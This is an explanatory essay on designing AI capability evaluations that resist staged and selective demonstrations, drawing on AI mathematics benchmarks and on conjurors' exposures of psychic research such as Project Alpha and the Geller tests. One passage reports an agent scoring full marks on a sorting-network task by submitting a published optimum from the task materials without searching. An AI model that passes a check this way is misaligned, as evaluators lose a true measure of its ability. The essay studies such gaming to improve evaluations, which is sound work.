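# Designing AI capability evaluations that resist staged and selective demonstrations

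## What separates a demonstration from a test of capability?

An AI capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Companies publish the results when they release a system, buyers use them to compare products, and governments consult them when judging whether a system could be dangerous. But much of what the public knows about AI comes from demonstrations, such as a film of a robot folding shirts, a live coding session on a stage, or an announcement that a model has solved a famous problem. In a demonstration, the presenter chooses the task, the conditions or what the audience sees. An honest demonstration shows that the system succeeded at least once, while an evaluation has to establish how often it succeeds, on which tasks, and with how much help.

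A *model* is the trained program at the centre of an AI system, which takes in text or images and produces an answer. The *prompt* is whatever someone gives the model to work from, including the question and any instructions, examples or hints. A *scaffold*, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around most models that supplies tools and memory, lets the model retry, selects among several answers and adds task-specific instructions. *Elicitation* is the effort people put into prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's best performance.

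A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so testers can give different systems the same test. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is an inference rather than a measurement, because anyone who reads 80% on a set of sums as skill at arithmetic has already assumed something about what that skill is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that the score also depends heavily on which examples the tester picks.

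First Proof, a project organised by a group of university mathematicians, has run both a loose public demonstration and a strict test of AI. It collects research problems that their contributors have solved but not published. In February 2026 the group posted ten of them and let anyone try them for a week with any AI. Participants ran their own systems, and nobody formally graded the entries. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that nobody could independently check that the AIs had worked without human help.

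The second batch came in June. The organisers ran four systems themselves on cloud machines they controlled, giving each one attempt at ten new problems, with a 24-hour limit and no further interaction (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). About thirty expert referees then graded the solutions, which were labelled with random animal names, such as Ocelot, instead of the systems' names. Running the systems themselves gave the organisers a *control*, a condition of a test that rules out one rival explanation of a success, in this case that a mathematician had secretly helped. The animal names were a form of *blinding*, which means withholding from a participant in a test information that could bias or leak the result.

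### The five slots of a capability claim

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, writes the general claim about AI and mathematics as a sentence with blanks: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each way of filling in the blanks gives a different claim, so two people can disagree about whether AI can do mathematics without contradicting each other.

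A *capability claim* is a statement that a specific AI system completes a specific kind of task at a stated rate, under stated conditions and with stated help. These five details are enough for AI systems in general.

Take an invented coding agent, Tern. (An agent is a model whose scaffold lets it act, in this case by editing files and running programs.) Its maker releases a two-minute film in which a programmer pastes in a complaint about a broken checkout page, code scrolls past, and the page works. "Tern fixes your bugs," says the narrator. Some months later an outside laboratory tests the product. A viewer of the film and a reader of the laboratory's report could fill the slots like this:

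| Slot | From the film | From the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | "Tern", version unknown | Tern 2.1, with a named model and the scaffold that customers get |
| Kind of task | Bugs, judging by one that the maker picked | Bugs in open-source Python projects: 200 drawn at random from reports newer than the model's training data |
| Success rate | One success, attempts unknown | 83 of 200, about 42% |
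| Conditions | Unknown; the film has cuts | One attempt per bug, one hour, $5 of computing, no internet; hidden tests decide what counts as fixed |
| Help received | None visible | The text of the bug report |

The film may be truthful, and Tern may do better than 42% in ordinary use, since the laboratory allowed it only one attempt and a small budget. But the film doesn't establish which bugs Tern can fix, how often it succeeds, or whether it needs help. A viewer who makes generous assumptions about these will believe that Tern fixes any bug, nearly always, unaided.

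Even careful reports can leave it unclear which system achieved a result. Seven of the ten problems in First Proof's second batch received at least one passing grade. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this total combines results from four systems, so 70% is not the score of any one of them. The best single entry solved six, by Castelvecchi's count.

The conditions of a test can decide whether a piece of work counts as a success. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five models on 68 open conjectures from a collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. In the same run, Astra also disproved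 a conjecture that Erdős had posed in 1931, but the score excludes this result because it took $405 of computing.

### Four ways a showing can mislead

Staging uses the setting, the footage or hidden human help to make a system seem to do something it did not do. Tern's maker could speed up the film, plant a bug with a known repair, or have an engineer type the fix off camera. The first two corrupt the conditions slot, and the third corrupts the help slot. Staging is dishonest when the maker conceals it from the audience, though a caption reading "sequence shortened" can turn some of it into ordinary illustration.

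A selective demonstration shows real successes but omits the failures or the number of attempts, so the success rate is wrong or missing. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade, each with a machine-checked proof, at a cost of roughly $2,000 in tokens. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not reported how many problems it had spent the same amount on without solving. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failed attempts on other major problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, but the company gave no number. OpenAI had called its list "a selection", so this was hardly a deception, but readers still cannot calculate a success rate from it.

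The reader lacks the *denominator*, the full number of attempts, tasks or model versions from which the reported successes came. Adamczewski and Bloom published theirs. Besides the benchmark run, they gave Astra many further attempts at the same conjectures, with larger budgets and varied settings, and across all of these it resolved five of the 68. The total cost exceeded $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. An announcement of the five alone would have been true but would have omitted 172 completed, unsuccessful attempts on 56 other conjectures. Repeated attempts can inflate a claim much more than this.

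Prompting misleads when the prompt contains part of the solution and the help slot does not record it. A programmer who tells Tern which file contains the bug has done some of the work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the help its model received on the company's February entries. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. They asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented, and passed work back and forth between it and ChatGPT for verification and style. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts by hand. The company judged that at least five of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct, and acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation". It openly disclosed this help, but readers cannot work out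 from its account how many problems the model would have solved without the suggestions.

A demonstration can mislead when people credit a model with what it did together with its surrounding software, called a scaffold. The scaffold can make a large difference. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored around 33% on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, with a simple scaffold. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. In the second batch of First Proof, a math test, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got four or five problems right. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that combined the same model with a "council" of other models to consult when stuck got six or seven, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

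Some of the ability shown in a demonstration can come from a stronger model that built the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a capable model built the scaffold for a weaker one, and the weaker model then performed much closer to the level of strong models, especially where the builder could spell out a decision procedure in advance.

None of this is deceptive in itself, since customers usually get the scaffold along with the model. But the score becomes misleading when someone quotes it without mentioning the scaffold. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that a claim about a model that omits how the testers elicited the performance is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Testers can also underestimate a model. A tester who stopped at the simple scaffold would have put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about half of what it could do, and weak elicitation can hide an ability altogether.

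### Claims about results and claims about processes

Announcements tend to combine claims about a result, such as that a proof is correct or a program passes its tests, with claims about the process, such as that the model found the proof alone and on its first attempt. The evidence often covers only the result.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which proposed an upper limit on how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians published a verification the same day. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), one of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had submitted it. Their check settled the mathematical result, but it did not test the claim that a general-purpose model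 reached it without human input. That claim, which may well be true, came from Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, in The Washington Post.

Checking a proof establishes only whether the finished text is correct. A model might have written that text unaided on its first run or its fortieth, after a mathematician suggested the key idea, or by reworking a forgotten paper. A correct proof would pass the check in every case, so passing does not change how likely each history is relative to the others. Only evidence that would look different under different histories can do that, such as a complete log, a fixed count of attempts, or a run that outsiders conducted.

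Computer checking has the same limit. Lean can check a formal proof, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of OpenAI's ten results. This is a gap in the evidence for the result itself, separate from any question about how it was produced.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) illustrates the extra work involved. An AI system called Aristotle had produced a Lean proof, so correctness was not the difficulty, but Lean could not check whether AI had solved the problem autonomously or whether the solution was new. One of the AI outputs was mistakenly thought to have built on a human's observation, which would have invalidated the claim of autonomy. Tao vouched that the work was autonomous. A forum participant known as KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved,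 then searched the literature and this time found none.

An agent can produce a correct result without using the capability a test is meant to measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a task that asked an agent to discover an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The task materials identified a published optimum with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted it, showed no sign of having searched for a network itself, and received full marks. The network works, but it is very weak evidence that the agent can discover such networks, because success did not require discovering one.

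The best-known case of this kind is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany who in 1904 tapped out correct answers to sums, even when his trainer was absent. This control ruled out only signals from the trainer. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, retells how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. The answers were correct and nobody had cheated, but Hans was reading small, involuntary changes of expression to know when to stop tapping.

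### Why compare AI tests with tests of psychic powers?

Scientists who tested people claiming psychic powers usually had to reckon with cheating, and their position was much like that of someone watching Tern's film. The presenter badly wanted to succeed, the effect was impressive if genuine, and the observer did not know how it could be faked. Training in physics or psychology gave little protection, because it teaches people to study nature, which does not adapt to the experimenter's habits. Conjurors knew the methods and could say which precaution was missing. In Project Alpha, two young conjurors passed as psychics in a university laboratory. Exposures by conjurors left a record of how particular controls failed against someone actively working around them. A company launching a product has some of the same motives and the same freedom to choose what the audience sees.

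The comparison has one large difference. No test has established a psychic power, so the question in those laboratories was whether there was anything to measure. AI systems have many well-established abilities, and the usual question is how strong they are. First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, gave five systems the same ten research problems and 24 hours, with no interactive human help. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil got nine right, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. These results show that AI can prove research-level theorems, but much in the other slots is still open to dispute. ProofCouncil, Astra and MerLean had web search switched on, and Siege declined to submit five of the problems, so its three out of ten is also three out of the five it answered.

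## How did conjurors expose weak controls in psychic research?

Project Alpha was a hoax in which two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, posed as psychics at a university laboratory in St. Louis. It began in 1979, and James Randi, the professional conjuror who coached them, revealed it at a press conference in January 1983. Randi presented it as a serious experiment on the scientists. He suspected that they could not keep trickery out of their tests without a conjuror's help.

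Parapsychologists, who study claimed powers such as telepathy, had often complained that they lacked the money for proper controls, according to The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha*. But James McDonnell, the founder of an aircraft company, gave Washington University $500,000 to run the St. Louis laboratory for five years. The laboratory's director, the physicist Peter Phillips, decided to study people who seemed to bend metal by thought, a form of what parapsychologists call psychokinesis.

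Randi wrote to Phillips with a list of warnings. He said experimenters should put only one test object in front of a subject at a time, and mark it permanently so that nobody could switch it. They should keep the number of people in the room small, refuse to let the subject change the procedure, and treat sudden demands as possible cover for a trick. An experimenter could follow all of these rules without knowing how any trick works. Randi also advised having a conjuror watch, and offered to do it himself at his own expense. Phillips answered that he was confident he could run proper experiments without him.

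Shaw and Edwards soon became the laboratory's star subjects. Accounts disagree about how much testing followed. The CIA's *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983), a background paper for American defence officials, puts it at about five weeks. A Washington Post article by Philip Hilts, attached to the same paper, gives more than 120 hours, and The Skeptic's Dictionary more than 160. Krippner's (2016) review of *The Project Alpha Papers* counts 13 sessions over three visits in the early phase, which ended in the summer of 1981. None of these accounts gives how many tricks the pair attempted or how many failed, so readers cannot calculate the hoax's success rate.

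### Six tricks and the controls that failed

Controls against trickery either prevent a trick (*barriers*) or reveal it afterwards (*detectors*). In one test the laboratory relied only on a detector. The experimenters put pictures into specially insulated envelopes, stapled them shut and sent Edwards alone into a quiet room to sense what was inside. They planned to examine the envelopes later. Edwards pulled out the staples, looked at the picture, pushed the staples back through the same holes and flattened them.

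Edwards once dropped a staple in the dark room and could not find it. Just before the experimenters opened the envelope, he asked to feel it once more, announced the contents and ripped it open himself, so nobody noticed the missing staple. The laboratory scored the trial as a hit, according to Hilts's article. A person in the room would have been a barrier to tampering. A signed paper seal over the flap would have revealed tampering better than staples, because Edwards could not have replaced it, but only if the experimenters opened the envelope themselves.

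Five other tricks got past different controls:

| Apparent effect | What the laboratory relied on | What the magicians did | What would have worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoons change shape | Measurements before and after, with paper tags on string to identify each spoon | Swapped the tags, so the second measurement was of a different spoon | One spoon on the table, permanently marked |
| Keys bend inside a closed fist | A rule that Edwards must not touch the keys | Picked them up and bent them while people were looking elsewhere | The experimenter checks each key for straightness immediately before closing a hand on it |
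| A metal rod bends in a plastic mould | A mould that let the subject touch the rod but not bend it | Bent the rod beforehand, held it at an angle that hid the bend, then slowly turned it in the mould | The experimenter measures the rod and puts it in the mould |
| Streaks of light appear on film | The experimenters' attention | Lifted the lens cap and took a picture when nobody was watching | The camera stays in the experimenter's hands |
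| Fuses blow early | Instruments that recorded when each fuse burned out | Palmed the good fuse and handed back a blown one, or pressed on one end of the fuse in its holder | The experimenter marks and tests each fuse, then mounts it out of reach |

Randi's list included the remedy for the spoons. The other remedies apply the same principle, that experimenters should keep control of an object from when they check it until the trial ends.

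The keys also show how a written report can leave out a trick. In an early report, Phillips described how he and three others had each held several straight keys in a closed fist while Edwards tried to influence them. Each time, one of the keys came out bent. Phillips wrote that Edwards "was never allowed contact with the keys". He was sincere, but his readers could not have spotted the trick because the report omitted the moment when it happened. If Phillips had filled in the slots of a capability claim, he would have wrongly written "none" under help received.

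With the rod and the fuses, too, the magicians performed the trick before the experimenters thought the test had started. A camera turned on when the subject began to concentrate would not have recorded it.

The laboratory filmed many sessions, but it let the subjects watch themselves on monitors and see the tapes afterwards. Shaw and Edwards would fail on purpose at a first attempt, study the recording to learn what the camera could see, and adjust the trick. When one camera operator watched closely for sleight of hand, Edwards asked for him as an assistant in an experiment, and a less careful operator took over the camera. Other tricks used the equipment itself. IFLScience's *Project Alpha* describes how the pair produced a "ghost" on a Polaroid by exposing the film twice, first to Edwards's face and then to another participant.

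Phillips suspected trickery at least once, after the magicians climbed through a window at night and left apparent psychic effects for the staff to find in the morning. According to Krippner, Phillips told a colleague that "a couple of young rascals" had got in through the window and tricked him. He did not tell his staff, because he could see no reason for the two to trick him. He later told The Washington Post that he had trusted his subjects completely and had at one point been 80 percent sure that their powers were real.

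The defence officials' paper made a similar mistake. It claimed that the government's own psychic research was safer than the work in St. Louis because a monitor watched the sessions, nobody disclosed the targets until the data were in, and the subjects had "extremely high ethical standards". Only the first two of these are controls. Phillips had also relied on his subjects' good character.

Randi had told the magicians to confess if anyone asked them directly whether they were faking, and he said nobody ever did. A university spokesman said the magicians had been confronted and had not confessed, but they remembered only hearing about rumours. Asking was a weak control in any case, since a real fraud would lie.

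### What changed in 1981

In August 1981 Phillips took a videotape of the pair to the convention of the Parapsychological Association, the field's professional body. He had asked Randi for a tape of faked metal-bending to show alongside it. In *The Project Alpha Papers* (Storm and Phillips, 2015), an archive of articles about the affair, Phillips recalls telling the audience that he was not claiming genuine psychokinesis and wanted advice on how to do better. The other parapsychologists were scathing, and many asked how his tape differed from Randi's.

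Phillips then told Shaw and Edwards that the exploratory phase was over. Michael Thalbourne joined as principal researcher late that year, and under him the staff ran an experiment on sensing drawings and another on psychokinesis, both with strict controls. They saw no psychic effects and stopped working with the pair in 1982.

The hoax is unusually informative because, unlike in most tests of psychics, somebody knew that the subjects, Shaw and Edwards, had no powers. Any apparent effect was therefore an error by the laboratory. The early procedures produced many such errors and the later ones produced none, but the comparison is imperfect because the staff had changed, rumours about the pair were spreading, and the magicians say they did not try to cheat in the final experiments. The results establish that the early controls were inadequate, but not that the later ones would have detected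 a real power, because nobody could supply a genuine psychic to test.

Phillips reasonably defends the early work as exploratory. He says the staff were looking for conditions in which the two could show what they could do, and meant to tighten the rules if anything promising turned up. According to Krippner, Randi himself had suggested in a letter that the laboratory begin with "essentially loose controls" and tighten them gradually. In a September 1981 press release, the laboratory stated that it did not claim conclusive evidence of psychic ability.

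The defence is weaker on what the laboratory published. The CIA paper says that the researchers never published anything that even remotely indicated psychic ability, but their short paper in the convention's proceedings reported apparent psychokinesis. Phillips acknowledges that he and his co-author added qualifiers such as "apparently" only after they had discussed the results with Randi and heard the rumour that their subjects were tricksters.

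Randi claimed too much. Skepchick's *No, James Randi Didn't Destroy Skepticism by Being Skeptical* (2020), a defence of Randi, concedes that in later years he said the researchers had been completely fooled, had been unwilling to accept help and had published several papers about the boys. They did eventually ask for his help, and they published no peer-reviewed papers about the boys. Hilts counts 22 warning letters from Randi, but in another version of the archive Phillips writes that only one said explicitly that the boys were frauds, and that it arrived after the laboratory had asked for advice. In April 1982 Randi had even given Phillips a mock award, the Straight Spoon, for reconsidering his loose controls.

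Randi did not mention the award when he announced the hoax, and he told Phillips in a letter that he felt no obligation to mention the experiments that were free of fraud. His announcement was therefore also a selective demonstration. But he covered the later period in a magazine article that year, and wrote that those who "pulled back from the brink deserve our applause".

Randi was also the source of an error in the New York Times, which quoted Krippner, then president of the Parapsychological Association, as calling the hoax a "magnificent experiment". Krippner had not said this. Randi later apologised and attributed the quotation to a member of Phillips's staff. Most of what is known about the individual tricks comes from Randi and the two magicians, so these errors are a reason for some caution about the details, but they give little reason to doubt that the pair cheated.

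### Was the hoax fair to the laboratory?

Krippner rejects the popular story that Randi closed the laboratory. McDonnell had paid for five years, and his death in 1980 meant nobody was likely to pay for more. Krippner thinks the publicity at worst spoiled attempts to get an extension.

The ethical complaints have more substance. Phillips objects that Randi lied to honest people outside a theatre, exposed them to public ridicule and damaged their reputations. Thalbourne felt this most, because he had never believed in the pair and had run the experiments that found nothing. The laboratory reportedly spent $10,000 on hosting and testing them. One parapsychologist wrote to Krippner that the scheme might have broken federal law, since it involved interstate travel and letters. Krippner declined to take legal action, partly because his association could not afford it.

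A planted subject can also mislead people outside the laboratory being tested. Berthold Schwarz, a psychiatrist in Florida, examined Shaw separately and wrote a monograph endorsing his powers, but later withdrew it. Schwarz had hoped that Shaw might help his seriously ill daughter. He said Shaw had encouraged that hope, but Shaw denied it.

The Skeptic's Dictionary defends the hoax as a necessary social experiment that was not meant to embarrass anyone. Parapsychologists had challenged Randi to reproduce psychic feats in their laboratories under the conditions they gave psychics. The best argument for secrecy is that if he had come under his own name, they would have watched him far more closely than they watched Shaw and Edwards, and he would have learned little about their usual controls.

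That argument justifies hiding the test from the experimenters, but it does not require hiding it from everyone. Companies hire people to try to break into their buildings and computers, and most of the staff need not know when the attempt will come. Someone at the university with authority over the laboratory could have approved a similar test, agreed in advance what would count as success and who would publish the result, and stopped it if it began to hurt outsiders. Randi had no such agreement with anyone. Even so, by March 1983 both he and Phillips were telling The Washington Post that the hoax had been worthwhile.

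Some of its effects were clearly good. In 1983 the Parapsychological Association resolved that researchers studying psychokinesis should have a magician present or consult one, though whether a magician needs to be in the room remained in dispute. John Beloff, a parapsychologist in Edinburgh, was already working with a young man who seemed to bend metal inside a sealed cube that he took home. Beloff's colleague Deborah Delanoy could detect no tampering. They sent the cube to Randi, who told them that someone had taken it apart and reassembled it. When they looked again, they could see how. Randi then supplied tamper-proof cubes, and Krippner reports that the young man never managed to bend anything inside them.

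### The Geller tests at Stanford Research Institute

In most tests of psychics, nobody confesses as the magicians in St. Louis did, so critics have to argue from gaps in the procedure. The most famous example is the testing of Uri Geller, an Israeli performer known for bending spoons, at Stanford Research Institute in California in 1972 and 1973. The physicists Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff described the results in the *Nature* paper *Information transmission under conditions of sensory shielding* (1974) and concluded that people could obtain information through some unknown sense.

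In one experiment, Targ and Puthoff put a die in a closed steel box, and one of them shook it. Geller then wrote down which face he thought was on top. In ten trials he passed twice and was right the other eight times. The chance of guessing all eight correctly is (1/6)⁸, or about one in 1.7 million. Targ and Puthoff gave it as roughly one in a million.

This calculation rules out luck and more or less rules out selective reporting. Even if the team had run a hundred such series and published only the best, the chance of a perfect one among them would have been about one in 17,000. But the odds don't show whether Geller could see the die. That depends entirely on the test conditions, and *Nature*'s readers learned very little about them.

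In 1981, the science writer Martin Gardner tried to find out more about the trials. His *How Not to Test a Psychic* (1983) points out that the paper did not report who shook the box, how long Geller took, whether he could touch the box or whether anyone filmed the trials. Targ had told another writer that Geller could put his hands on the box, as a dowser might. Puthoff told Gardner that the trials took less than a minute each and were spread over "two or three" days. Another author, D. Scott Rogo, had heard that they were spread over a week. Puthoff then checked his records and settled on three days.

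He also disclosed that nobody had filmed any of the eight successes. The institute's film about Geller shows a single die trial, which did not count because Geller passed. He had guessed correctly but did not feel confident. Puthoff explained that the cameraman was there mainly to film attempts at psychokinesis. The team had fitted in a few die trials before Christmas, asked for a film once they saw successes, and never got round to making more.

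Randi suggested that Geller had found a way to peek into the box. This is a *counter-explanation*, a specific account of how a success could happen without the claimed ability. Gardner, who knew a lot about cheating with dice, found Randi's explanation convincing. Randi also alleged that the filmed trial was a re-enactment, which Puthoff and the cameraman firmly denied. Puthoff said he was willing to consider that Geller had peeked, but that the film ruled it out. Gardner replied that Geller would hardly have peeked while being filmed. The film can't settle the dispute because it shows only one guess, with a one-in-six chance of being right, under conditions that may have differed from the other trials.

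Gardner offered to pay for copies of the original records but received no answer. He showed that the published experiment gave no adequate grounds for excluding the possibility that Geller peeked, though he never showed that Geller did. He argued that only a knowledgeable magician at the table or an unbroken film of all ten trials could have ruled out every way of cheating. A locked box that Geller could not touch would at least have prevented him from peeking.

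In other tests, Geller tried to reproduce drawings while a shielded room separated him from the experimenters. David Marks and Richard Kammann, two psychologists in New Zealand, argued in *The Psychology of the Psychic* (1980) that Geller might have seen the drawings through a hole in the room's wall, and that an intercom might have let him hear the experimenters discuss them. Rogo, who inspected the room in 1981, answered that a plate covered the hole and that the wall was so thick that the hole gave only a narrow view.

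The journalist Joseph Hanlon, who had investigated the tests for two months, made a bolder suggestion. According to Time's *New Flap Over Uri*, he noted that Geller's sponsor, Andrija Puharich, held 56 patents, mostly in medical electronics, and might have implanted a tiny radio receiver in one of Geller's teeth. Hanlon had no direct evidence of this. During the tests, someone could have checked for the peephole, the intercom and the radio with a tape measure, a recording or a dental examination, but years later critics and experimenters could only argue about them.

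Before Geller appeared on Johnny Carson's television talk show, Carson took Randi's advice and kept Geller and his entourage away from the spoons. With this simple barrier in place, Geller produced no effects. According to Church Times, his believers took the failure as proof that his powers were genuine, since a trick would have worked on demand. One failure on television is not strong evidence against an ability, but someone who counts both success and failure in its favour is no longer testing it. Skeptical Inquirer (1984), a magazine that often published Randi's work, reported that most parapsychologists had stopped believing in Geller by then, largely because of Randi.

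Randi acknowledged, at least in his formal statements, that copying a psychic's feat by trickery shows only that the conditions allowed a trick, not that the psychic used one. Targ and Puthoff were less cautious about ruling trickery out. *Psychics and Scientists*, a review of their book *Mind-Reach*, explains that they classed a result as "hard" evidence if they could not work out how trickery, faulty instruments or accidental cues might have produced it. Under that rule, an experimenter who knows less about conjuring will count more results as hard evidence.

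## Why do careful observers miss a trick?

Peter Phillips and his staff in St. Louis were trained scientists who filmed many of their sessions, and two teenagers still fooled them. Richard Wiseman (1992), in *The Assessment of Psychic Claimants*, tried to work out where such observers go wrong. He was a psychologist who had also worked as a professional magician, and he concentrated on feats that anyone can see, such as a bending spoon or a rising table. In his model, the observer decides what kind of event this is, thinks of ways to fake it, judges which of them are plausible, sets up controls against those, and finally assesses the result. (He adds a step for deciding whether the conditions suit the supposed power, which matters mainly when a claimant objects to a control.)

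A mistake at one step usually carries over into the next, since people rarely set up a control against a method they have not thought of. Wiseman built the model from conjuring manuals, accounts of exposed mediums and his own experience. He tested only the part about memory by experiment, so the model is more useful as a checklist than as a proven theory of deception.

### How performers defeat the first three steps

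An observer first decides whether a demonstration is a magic trick, a hoax or a genuine psychic feat. Wiseman calls this *framing*, and it affects everything that follows, because people who expect a trick look for one. A fake psychic therefore tries to seem unable or unwilling to cheat. Wiseman quotes Fuller's 1980 manual of fake psychic trickery, which advises the performer to wait until a researcher carelessly leaves a sealed target drawing unguarded, and then scold him for it. The aim is to make the researcher think that a cheat would have kept quiet and looked inside.

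Observers can hold on to a false explanation even after being told the truth. In a 1980 experiment by Singer and Benassi, a performer faked psychic feats for two groups of students. The experimenter had told one group to expect a magician and the other to expect psychic abilities, but about two thirds of each group decided that the performer was psychic. The experimenter then stressed to another group that the performer was a magician, and 58% of them still thought he was psychic.

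Next, the observer looks for counter-explanations. Performers can interfere by suggesting a wrong one. In a trick called "Where Did the Ducks Go?", the magician puts several ducks into a box on a table with a suspiciously long cloth. He takes the box apart, sends the pieces offstage, and the ducks are gone. The audience is sure they are under the table until he pulls off the cloth and shows they are not. By then, few people have wondered whether the ducks were carried offstage behind one side of the box. Wiseman advises researchers to keep looking for other explanations after they have found one they like.

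At the third step, the observer discards explanations that seem implausible. Observers may discard a method because the performer did not use it last time, so performers repeat an effect with a different method. For one of his experiments, Wiseman filmed a magician who appeared to bend a key by switching it for a bent one, and then bent a fork that he had weakened beforehand. A viewer who suspects a switch can see that the fork never goes out of sight, and one who suspects preparation can see that the magician did not touch the keys before the trick began. Each performance seems to rule out the method used in the other, although neither method could have produced both effects.

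Observers also misjudge what is physically possible. One of the two New Zealand psychologists who investigated Uri Geller found his room key bent after showing it to Geller. He had assumed that nobody could bend such a key by hand, but then he straightened it with his own hands.

### More trouble than the trick seems worth

People often reject an explanation for a trick because the method would take too much work, and magicians count on this. The essay *Hacking Smartphone ESP Apps* quotes the magician Teller's advice: "Make the secret a lot more trouble than the trick seems worth." Teller and his partner Penn once produced 500 live cockroaches from a top hat on the desk of the talk-show host David Letterman. They prepared for weeks. An entomologist supplied slow-moving cockroaches and taught the two magicians to pick them up, and the pair built a secret compartment from foam-core, one of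 the few materials that cockroaches cannot cling to. A viewer would probably reject any explanation that required this much preparation.

The same essay describes a test that looks hard to cheat. A spectator hands over her own phone, with an app that hides a target behind one of several blank squares, and the performer finds the target far more often than expected by chance. But the performer could have commissioned and released the app himself, with a hidden way to learn the answers. The essay puts the cost at perhaps thousands of dollars, less than the price of many stage tricks. That would be an absurd amount to spend on fooling one spectator, but he could reuse the app on anyone who had installed it.

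Performers can also put the effort into habits. The magician Ching Ling Foo produced a large fish bowl that he had been carrying between his legs under a long robe. Carrying it forced him to walk with his legs apart, so he always walked that way, even without the bowl. John Ramsey, a Scottish conjuror, once ate a meal with four balls hidden in his hand in case his friends asked for a trick. They did, and could not work out when he had picked up the balls.

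None of this makes an elaborate explanation likely. Investigators can also make the opposite mistake of proposing a complicated method and overlooking simpler ones. Wiseman's example is Joseph Hanlon's suggestion that Geller had a radio in his tooth. A sensible observer estimates how much effort each method would take and compares it with what success would be worth to the performer, instead of asking whether she would go to the trouble herself. Wiseman also recommends that researchers leave a margin of safety by assuming that a trick takes less skill than they think and that the claimant has more.

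### Barriers, detectors and false confidence

The fourth step is to set up controls. If a claimant might bend a spoon by hand, investigators could seal the spoon in a glass tube to prevent this and film the claimant's hands to detect it. Some controls are hidden from the claimant. The physicist John Hasted tested children who seemed to bend metal, and sometimes gave them a piece that looked soft but was brittle, so that anyone who used force would probably snap it.

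Observers have to interpret a result differently depending on whether they used a barrier or a detector. If a straight spoon bends inside a tube that nobody has opened, the claimant did not bend it by hand. If it bends in front of a camera, the observer still has to ask whether the film would have shown the trick. Even when a detector catches something, people can dispute what it means. In 1933 the investigator Harry Price used a single photograph to accuse the medium Rudi Schneider of freeing an arm to move a handkerchief. Schneider's defenders replied that the flash might have made him jerk his arm. Wiseman therefore recommends detectors that give unambiguous evidence, and to protect honest claimants as well, he advises researchers to work out beforehand which innocent causes could produce the same evidence.

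The human eye is a poor detector of tricks. After watching Geller bend a key for about two minutes, Hasted wrote that he could not have kept up such close attention for much longer. Even fresh attention can fail, as in the Vanishing Ball trick that Rensink and Kuhn (2015) describe in *A framework for using magic to study the mind*. A magician throws a ball into the air twice, then only pretends to throw it while his gaze follows the path it would have taken. Spectators typically see the ball rise and disappear on the pretend throw, although it stays in his hand.

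A control that tests for the wrong trick can do harm by making the observer more confident without good reason. Suppose someone watches a table rise and puts the chance of hidden thread at 60%, of some other trick at 39% and of a real power at 1%. She sweeps an arm all round the table and establishes that there is no thread. The other two possibilities keep their proportions, so she should now put 97.5% on another trick and 2.5% on a real power. An observer who made the same check but had considered only thread or a real power would now be certain of the power, because she had left no room for methods she had not thought of.

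A performer who learns what the observer suspects can make sure to pass every check. When Eric Dingwall investigated the medium Mina Crandon in the 1920s, he had to give her husband a signed copy of his notes on each séance before attending the next. Dingwall pointed out that if she was cheating, she would know which method he had begun to suspect and could switch to another.

Controls can also cover the wrong period. Wiseman lists six ways a performer can trick an observer. The performer can mislead the observer about the object's starting state, or tamper with the object before the controls begin, while they are running or after they end. He can exploit a property of the object unknown to the observer, such as congealed oil in a stopped watch that loosens in a warm hand and lets the watch restart. Or he can mislead the observer when she examines the object again.

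An observer who suspects the right method may still choose a weak control. A spectator who expects a magician to swap a torn napkin for a whole one may look for an identifying mark on the original, but the magician can put the same mark on the duplicate. A control that does not depend on guessing the method is safer. Searching for thread rules out only thread, but keeping the performer and any helpers away from the table before and during the test also rules out most methods that nobody has thought of.

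The last step is to assess the outcome, when the performer needs an excuse for anything incriminating. In a case reported in 1906, sitters found a false moustache in a room where the medium Christopher Chambers had been producing spirits. He explained that whiskers were difficult to materialise, so his spirit guide had made a false moustache and left it as a souvenir. If an observer accepts excuses like this, nothing can count as evidence of cheating.

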